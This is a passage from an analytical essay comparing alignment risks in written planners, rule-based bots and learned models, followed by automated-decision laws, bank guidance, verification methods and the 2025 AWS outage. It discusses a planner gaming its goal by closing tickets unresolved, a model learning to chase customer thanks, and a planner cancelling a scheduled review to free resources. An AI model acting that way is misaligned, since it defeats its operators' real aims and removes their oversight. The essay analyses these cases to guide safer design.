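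An engineer could have found the original fault without running anything. A symbolic planner works from a description of the starting state, a list of actions with their conditions and effects, and a goal. In the ticket planner's list, "resolve" and "close" both remove a ticket from the open count, but "resolve" is assigned ten times the cost, so the planner chooses "close".

Now suppose the company instead trains a model to handle tickets and rewards it for reducing the open count. The engineer could still spot the mistake by reading the reward. But the model might learn the wrong goal even if the reward is correct. Suppose the company rewards only resolved tickets, and nearly every resolved conversation in the training data ends with the customer saying thank you. The model might learn to get thanks, whether or not it has fixed anything. The engineer couldn't discover this by reading the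 code, and would have to test the model on cases where customers say thank you but their tickets aren't resolved, or the reverse, much as the researchers did when they moved the coin.

Reading a planner's code has limits too. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that side effects are typically hard to identify at design time if they don't stop the system from completing its task. The ticket planner might resolve complaints fastest by giving everyone a full refund, and the number of resolved tickets would look excellent. An engineer can anticipate that when the planner has two actions, but with 2,000 she would also have to run it on realistic cases and check what it proposes.

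### Does alignment cover everything that optimises?

A serious objection to tying alignment to learning is that the alignment problem comes from optimisation, and training is just one way to build an optimiser. The ticket planner supports this objection because it learned nothing, yet it pursued an objective that its manager didn't really want.

Wiener supports this objection with the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory doesn't need to learn anything for this to happen. Wiener advises anyone who can't easily stop a machine once it is running to make sure before starting it that they have given it the goal they actually want.

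In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) makes the argument more general. He describes a "standard model" of AI, in which people define a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. This model covers both programs that find the most efficient sequence of actions to reach a goal and reinforcement learning agents. He notes that control theorists and operations researchers work in the same way. In his view, catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly.

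These arguments refute the claim that alignment problems begin with training, but they apply less directly to bot A, which doesn't search for anything. Because bot A can't look for loopholes in its £50 rule, a customer has to discover that three small claims will get past it. A planner can find such a loophole by itself, so its objective needs more careful checking than a fixed rule of the same length.

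However, the same problem can require different methods. The ticket planner has no weights to train and writes no reasoning to monitor, so most of the assessor's checklist would be as useless for it as for bot A. Learning also adds problems. Wiener distinguished machines with a rigid policy from those that change their policy with experience. He reported that learning programs could beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he concluded that people cannot fully control the learning machines they make.

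So the ticket planner is an alignment case in the wide sense, but most current alignment methods don't apply to it, though some researchers have designed methods with planners in mind.

### Methods for planners

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) studies planners whose actions have fixed effects and whose goals a person writes down. It calls a stated goal misaligned if some sequence of actions would achieve it without achieving what the person actually wants. The goal "no open tickets" is misaligned by this definition, because closing every ticket achieves it even if the underlying problems remain unsolved.

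In the main example, someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea, and the easiest plan uses some poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good tea but didn't think to say so. Suppose she also suggests that the robot fetch the ladder, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb, so it can't follow her plan, but it can simulate the plan using her beliefs about what robots can do. In the simulated result, the good leaves are in the tea and the ladder is by the cupboard. Her true goal must be some part of that result, so the robot needs to find out which parts matter, with as few questions as possible, and then work out its own way to achieve them.

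Mechergui and Sreedharan trace the error to the user's mistaken beliefs about the robot, which a better language for writing goals wouldn't correct. The ticket manager may have made a similar mistake by assuming the planner couldn't close a ticket without resolving it. If she confirms each missing condition herself, the corrected goal is still written rather than learned, and the planner still has no learned component.

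Russell's remedy is more ambitious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence. One result is that such a machine has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off, and may have a reason to let them. Suppose that the ticket planner is considering closing all tickets over a year old. It estimates a 70% chance that the company would welcome this, worth 60 points, and a 30% chance that the company would hate it, worth −100. If it acts at once, the expected value is

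0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (−100) = 12

If it lets the manager stop it, and she knows what the company wants, the expected value is

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 = 42

A planner that was certain of the 60 points would expect 60 whether or not it asked, so it would gain nothing by asking. The calculation also depends on the manager's judgement, because asking a manager who approves everything gains nothing.

A single veto is an ordinary input, like a road closure in a route planner. But Russell wants the machine to keep learning about preferences from what people do. If the planner stores an estimate of those preferences, updates it after each veto and uses it for later decisions, the estimate is fitted to feedback, so the planner has a learned component. For a written planner, Russell's full remedy replaces a fixed objective that people can read with a learned one that they have to test. This may be worthwhile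 for a household robot but seems excessive for a ticket queue.

Another approach penalises a planner for closing off options. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends that an agent keep its ability to pursue many plausible objectives if it will learn the true one only later. A planner with this penalty would avoid closing tickets in bulk if it couldn't reopen them. The thesis also argues that optimal agents tend to seek power, for example by taking resources that others could have used. The argument is about optimality, so it isn't limited to agents that learned their behaviour.

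This matters for a written planner if its actions can affect its own limits. Suppose the ticket planner can request more budget or cancel a scheduled review. If cancelling the review frees 15 units of staff time, cancelling it scores higher under the corrected objective, because 15 units will resolve one more ticket. A planner with no such action can't include it in a plan, however good its search is. So the engineer should check the action list for actions that affect the planner's budget, permissions or supervision, and remove any the planner doesn't need.

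Planners with a learned score need both kinds of checking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a planner that uses one model to predict the effects of its actions and another to evaluate them. If the evaluating model is biased, better predictions can make matters worse, because the planner pursues the wrong goal more competently. For example, a ticket planner might use a trained model to estimate customer satisfaction, and that model might overrate long apologies. Customers would then receive more of them as the planner got better at predicting how each reply would affect the estimate. Retraining could correct the satisfaction model, but it wouldn't remove "cancel the review" from the action list.

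## Rules and engineering methods that still apply

A landlord could screen rental applicants with one line of code that rejects anyone whose monthly income is below three times the rent. A person wrote that rule, so the code has no weights for an alignment method to change, and the US federal definition of AI excludes it. But a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 probably covers it, because the law's coverage depends on what a program decides about people.

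### Laws on automated decisions

Colorado passed a law about AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new Act on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the change as a shift of focus from "artificial intelligence" to "automated decision-making technology".

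Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines this technology as one that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" for making, guiding or assisting a decision about an individual. The definition doesn't require the technology to be trained. Bot A, the refund bot that runs only on typed rules, meets the definition because it reads a customer's order and decides whether to issue a refund.

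However, the Act's duties apply only when the technology materially influences a "consequential decision", which is one about education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits. Ordinary shop refunds aren't on the list, so the duties don't apply to bot A, or to bot D even though it uses a language model. They do apply to the landlord's script, because it decides who can rent a home. Its output meets the Act's test for material influence because it is more than a trivial factor in that decision and affects the outcome.

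The Act also lists 14 kinds of technology that don't count, including calculators, databases and spell-checkers. Spreadsheets are on the list only if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning, foundation models or large language models, so technique still matters. If the landlord's spreadsheet turns a cell red when an applicant earns less than three times the rent, and an employee then studies each application, the Act excludes the spreadsheet. If a consultant runs a regression on past tenants' arrears and lowers the multiple from 3 to 2.7, the new number is learned, but it's unclear whether the spreadsheet "uses" machine learning.

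California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. The California rules cover a program only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer's involvement counts if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

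California's rules also apply only to businesses that its privacy act covers, while Colorado's have no size threshold. The California act covers businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle personal information about at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or make over half their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

| System | Colorado | California |
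|---|---|---|
| Bot A, deciding shop refunds | Outside: refunds aren't a listed subject | Outside, for the same reason |
| Landlord's script, rejecting applicants by itself | Inside | Inside if the privacy act covers the landlord |
| The same script, with an employee who properly reviews every case | Inside if the output still materially influences the decision | Outside |
| A state agency's benefits rules engine | Outside, according to the Department of Law | Outside: public benefits aren't a listed subject |

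A benefits rules engine is a program that applies written eligibility rules to people's claims for public money. A state agency's engine is outside Colorado's Act, even though the Act specifically mentions eligibility for public benefits. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the Department of Law stated in October that the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments, although the Department encourages them to comply voluntarily. If a federal agency ran the same engine, it would be outside OMB's AI memorandum because people wrote all the rules. Either agency still has to follow the law that determines who is entitled to the benefit.

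### What an applicant can ask for

Under Colorado's Act, the landlord must tell applicants that she uses the script. If it rejects someone, she has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the script's role in it. The applicant can then ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data and for a human review, which the landlord must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

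These duties are often easier to meet for a written rule than for a trained model. "You earn 2.6 times the rent and we require 3" fully explains the script's decision. A company that sells such a script must describe the categories of data used to train it, and can meet this duty by stating that it used no training data.

Data correction and human review fix different errors. If someone typed an applicant's monthly income as $1,300 instead of $3,100, correcting the data solves the problem. But suppose a retired applicant has a small pension and $400,000 in savings. Her data is accurate, and the fault is in a rule that ignores savings. Only human review can help her, and only if the reviewer will look beyond the rule. The Act requires a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision, who considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output".

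The review would probably help only this one applicant. The Act doesn't require the landlord to change the rule, so the script would keep rejecting retired applicants until someone noticed the pattern in the reviews and rewrote the requirement.

It isn't clear when the state will start enforcing the Act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a federal court has temporarily barred him from doing so (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). Until 2030, he must also give a business 60 days to fix a violation he thinks it can fix, unless the business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The detailed rules were still in draft in October.

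A program outside Colorado's Act can still be subject to other laws. The Colorado General Assembly wrote that using automated technology for a consequential decision doesn't excuse anyone from existing duties, including those on discrimination and consumer protection. The same principle is sensible for bot A. If the shop's terms promise a refund and the bot wrongly refuses it, the shop has still broken its terms.

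### Bank guidance that leaves out both rules and agents

US bank regulators take a different approach, closer to a technique test. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as "deterministic rule-based processes and software" if neither their design nor their use is based on such theories.

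The guidance would therefore not cover bot A if a bank used it to refund card fees. But it would cover a program that prices a stock option with a formula from financial theory, even if the program always gave the same answer for the same inputs and people had chosen all its numbers. So the guidance leaves out many deterministic systems, but it can cover some that have no learned component.

A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as new and quickly changing, so the guidance does not cover Bot D either. It could cover Bot C's photograph classifier, because it applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. Bot B is harder to place, since one fitted limit is hardly a complex method. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

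The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. Some of the guidance's methods would suit bot A well. In *outcomes analysis*, for example, staff compare a model's outputs with what later happened. If the shop grouped a month of automatic refunds by order, it would see three £40 payments for one £120 coat.

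### What engineering methods can show

Software engineers have long had methods for checking programs that people wrote. These methods mostly compare a program with its specification. Bot A's rule about the coat was already wrong in the specification, so the bot can pass most of these checks.

| Method | What it can show about bot A | Would it find the problem with the coat? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements tracing | Each rule in the code comes from a written requirement and has a test | No: the requirement itself allows three separate claims |
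| Code review | A second engineer finds no fault in the code | Only if she thinks about how customers might split a claim |
| Staged release | The new version works on a small share of claims | Unlikely: each payment looks normal |
| Formal verification | A stated property holds for every possible claim | Only if someone states the right property |
| Fixed limits on actions | Losses can't exceed a set amount in a given period | No, but they limit the cost |

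In *requirements tracing*, engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For bot A, they would link the requirement "pay recent claims under £50" to the line that makes the comparison and to tests at £49.99 and £50. They could then use the links to find unimplemented requirements or code that no requirement covers.

Formal verification gives stronger evidence because it covers every input and not just the ones in the tests. Let aᵢ be the amount of claim i, dᵢ the number of days since delivery, and pᵢ the amount the bot pays automatically. An engineer could prove that, for every claim,

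pᵢ > 0 implies aᵢ < 50 and dᵢ ≤ 30

This shows that no unusual input can make the bot pay a large or late claim. The customer with the coat doesn't violate it, because each of her claims is for £40. The shop really wanted a limit on each item it sold. For every item k, it wanted

Σ pᵢ < 50, adding up all the claims about item k

If the engineer tries to prove this property, the solver will find a counterexample with two £40 claims. The counterexample exposes the mistake at once, but somebody has to think of the property first. A proof can also depend on assumptions about the outside world, such as that the courier's delivery date is correct.

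With a *staged release*, the shop sends a small share of claims to the new version before it switches over. A rare fault can fail to show up in a small share, just as bot C's old classifier would probably not show up in a tester's 200 claims. Staff also have to recognise the fault, which is easy if the bot crashes and much harder if it makes a plausible payment to the wrong person.

Fixed limits work even when nobody understands the fault. If the shop caps automatic refunds at £5,000 a day and staff notice a problem on the third day, the bot can't have paid out more than £15,000. Trading firms can likewise check each order before it reaches the exchange and refuse any that would take the firm's total position over a limit. The check has to run outside the program that chooses the orders, or a bug in that program might also disable the check.

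### When the tests share the mistake

Suppose a benefits agency pays up to £400 a fortnight, less 50p for every £1 a person earns above £100 in that fortnight. The agency wants to find past overpayments, but its tax records contain only annual incomes, so someone writes a requirement to divide each person's annual income by 26.

A man has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives £400 each time, or £5,200 in total. He then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns £1,500 a fortnight for the rest of the year. His annual income is £19,500, so the program calculates that he earned £750 in every fortnight. For each of the 13 fortnights when he claimed, it finds an overpayment of

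0.5 × (750 − 100) = £325

and it sends him a demand for £4,225 that he doesn't owe.

The program has no bug in the usual sense. Testers would take their expected answers from the requirement, so they would also divide by 26 and their tests would pass. A proof that the code follows the requirement would also succeed. A staged release might show only a large number of people with debts, as the agency expected.

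To catch the error, someone has to compare the results with facts that didn't come from the requirement. Before sending any letters, the agency could check the debts in 200 randomly chosen cases against payslips. If one person in five had uneven earnings, the division would get the income pattern wrong in about 40 of those cases. A lawyer could also find the problem by asking whether the benefits law assesses income by the year or by the fortnight.

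The man's right to correct his data wouldn't help him, because the annual figure is accurate. He needs a reviewer who will look at his payslips. If the agency sends 50,000 demands in a month, individual reviews will come too late for many people, so it should also cap the number of demands until it has checked a sample.

### The AWS outage

A disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, shows how these methods apply to software that acts by itself. It began on 19 October 2025 in AWS's Northern Virginia region and lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a series of failures in automated systems and mentions no learned component in any of them.

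The first failure was in the software that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a service's name into the numerical addresses of computers. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS automated the updates. One program, the Planner, writes plans that assign traffic to load balancers, which spread requests across many computers. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans.

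With invented plan numbers, the fault worked like this:

1. The first Enactor picks up plan 10, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts to apply it. Unusual delays hold it up.
2. The Planner writes many more plans. The second Enactor applies plan 30 to every address.
3. The second Enactor then starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than plan 30.
4. Meanwhile, the first Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main regional address and replaces plan 30 with plan 10. It doesn't repeat its check, which is now out of date.
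5. The clean-up deletes plan 10 because it is so old, and all the numerical addresses for DynamoDB's main address disappear.

New connections to DynamoDB through that address failed from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The missing plan also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply a newer plan. Engineers had to restore the records by hand, which they did at 2:25 a.m.

As in the Remote Agent deadlock, a program checked something and then acted after the situation had changed, so ordinary tests could easily miss the error. A model checker could have found it if engineers had included long delays and the clean-up in their model and specified that the plan in use must always exist. A code reviewer might also have asked why the clean-up could delete a plan without checking whether it was in use.

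### Three further failures in the same outage

The outage continued after AWS repaired DynamoDB. AWS's service for renting out computing power relies on a manager program that holds a temporary lease on each physical machine. While DynamoDB was down, the leases slowly expired. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out, and it queued more.

For example, suppose 2,000 machines need a lease, the manager can process 50 a minute, and an attempt expires after 10 minutes. The manager completes 500 in time. If it must still process the 1,500 expired attempts, that takes another 30 minutes, and the retries queued behind them expire in the meantime, so it never catches up.

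AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the manager's computers, which cleared the queues. A test that expired all the leases at once would probably have revealed the problem. AWS has since said it is building tests of this recovery process and will limit incoming work according to the length of the queue in another part of the system.

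The third failure involved health checks. AWS's network load balancers stop sending traffic to any machine that fails a check. During the recovery, new machines came into service before their network settings had reached them, so some alternately failed and passed the checks although nothing was wrong with them. The system kept removing machines and putting them back, and this extra work overloaded the health checks. The system then automatically moved traffic away from whole zones, which reduced capacity further. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off this automatic response, and the healthy machines came back into service.

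The health-check failure looks like a specification error. The rule "remove machines that fail the check" works when failing means that a machine is broken, but here it often meant that the settings were late. AWS's remedy is a fixed limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove. The rule can still be wrong under this limit, but it can't remove most of the working machines.

Customers also couldn't open support cases for nearly three hours. AWS had designed its Support Center to ignore an account-information system if that system failed to respond, but had no rule for invalid responses. During the outage, the system returned invalid information, and the Support Center blocked legitimate customers. A test that deliberately fed the Support Center invalid information would have caught this flaw.

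An AI alignment framework would have added very little to any of this. The Planner's weights are shares of traffic, and AWS doesn't describe training them, so most alignment methods would have had as little to act on as in bot A. The framework's general-purpose controls could have helped, but engineers can use those without calling the software AI.

### Should technique or effect trigger a rule?

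The best argument for rules based on effect is that the people affected have the same interests whatever technique a program uses. Suppose two landlords each reject an applicant who earns 2.6 times the rent. One requires 3 times the rent because her father always did, and the other requires 2.7 times because a regression on past tenants produced that number. Both applicants are denied a home, and both need to know why and have someone check the figures. A law that applied only to learned systems would give those rights only to the second applicant, and would give the second landlord a reason to replace the regression's number with an untested one.

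An effect-based rule is also easier for the public to use. An applicant knows she didn't get the flat, but she can't see whether someone fitted the limit to data. A landlord who bought the software may not know either. The National Law Review's *The Statute Was the Threat. The Rule is the Invoice* (2026) makes a similar point about Colorado's draft rules for lenders, which depend on whether the lender can explain a decision to the person it rejected, not on how sophisticated its model is.

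Supporters of rules based on technique can answer that some of the most serious risks don't begin with a decision about a person, such as the risk that a powerful model might help someone attack a power grid. The National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) contrasts Colorado's approach with laws aimed at developers of the most advanced models. An Illinois law signed in July 2026, for example, requires certain large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with independent audits every year from 2028. Those duties make sense before anyone has used the model for a particular purpose, because lawmakers who waited for an effect on an identifiable person could act too late.

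Trained models also need checks that written rules like the landlord's don't, such as testing bot C on photographs that the vendor has never seen.

Cost is another objection to effect-based rules, because so much ordinary software influences decisions about people. Colorado's long list of exclusions reflects this problem. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state hasn't published a quantitative estimate of compliance costs. He asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, and for a narrower presumption about when software materially influences a decision. The Chamber represents the businesses that would pay, but its request for an estimate is reasonable. Without one, it's hard to know whether a small landlord would improve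 her process or stop using the script and make the same decisions less consistently by hand.

OMB's memoranda for US federal agencies combine both triggers. An agency first asks whether a system is AI, and then whether its effects are serious enough for the stricter requirements. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, consider it important that the definition includes simple models, such as the logistic regressions that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to assess patients' health risks. They also find that the Trump administration largely kept the Biden memorandum's coverage and structure but gave less priority to bias and equity. That is some evidence that governments with different aims can agree on which effects matter.

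But the first question still excludes systems that would matter under the second. If doctors replaced the veterans' regressions with a points table they had written themselves, the memorandum would no longer apply, even though the table could affect the same patients just as much. The stricter requirements include testing before use and monitoring afterwards, which would be worthwhile for both versions.

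It may be better to decide separately what triggers each duty. Documenting training data has no purpose when there was no training, but a right to human review is useful whenever a program can refuse someone a home. Colorado's Act already does some of this, since it applies to written rules but requires information about training data only to the extent that the developer knows of any.

Even a law with both triggers could fail to cover the AWS outage. The software that failed had no known learned component and wasn't making decisions about individuals, yet it stopped customers from using services they relied on. To find the fault in the Enactor, someone would have had to test what happened when one copy ran late, and rules on automated decisions wouldn't have required that test.
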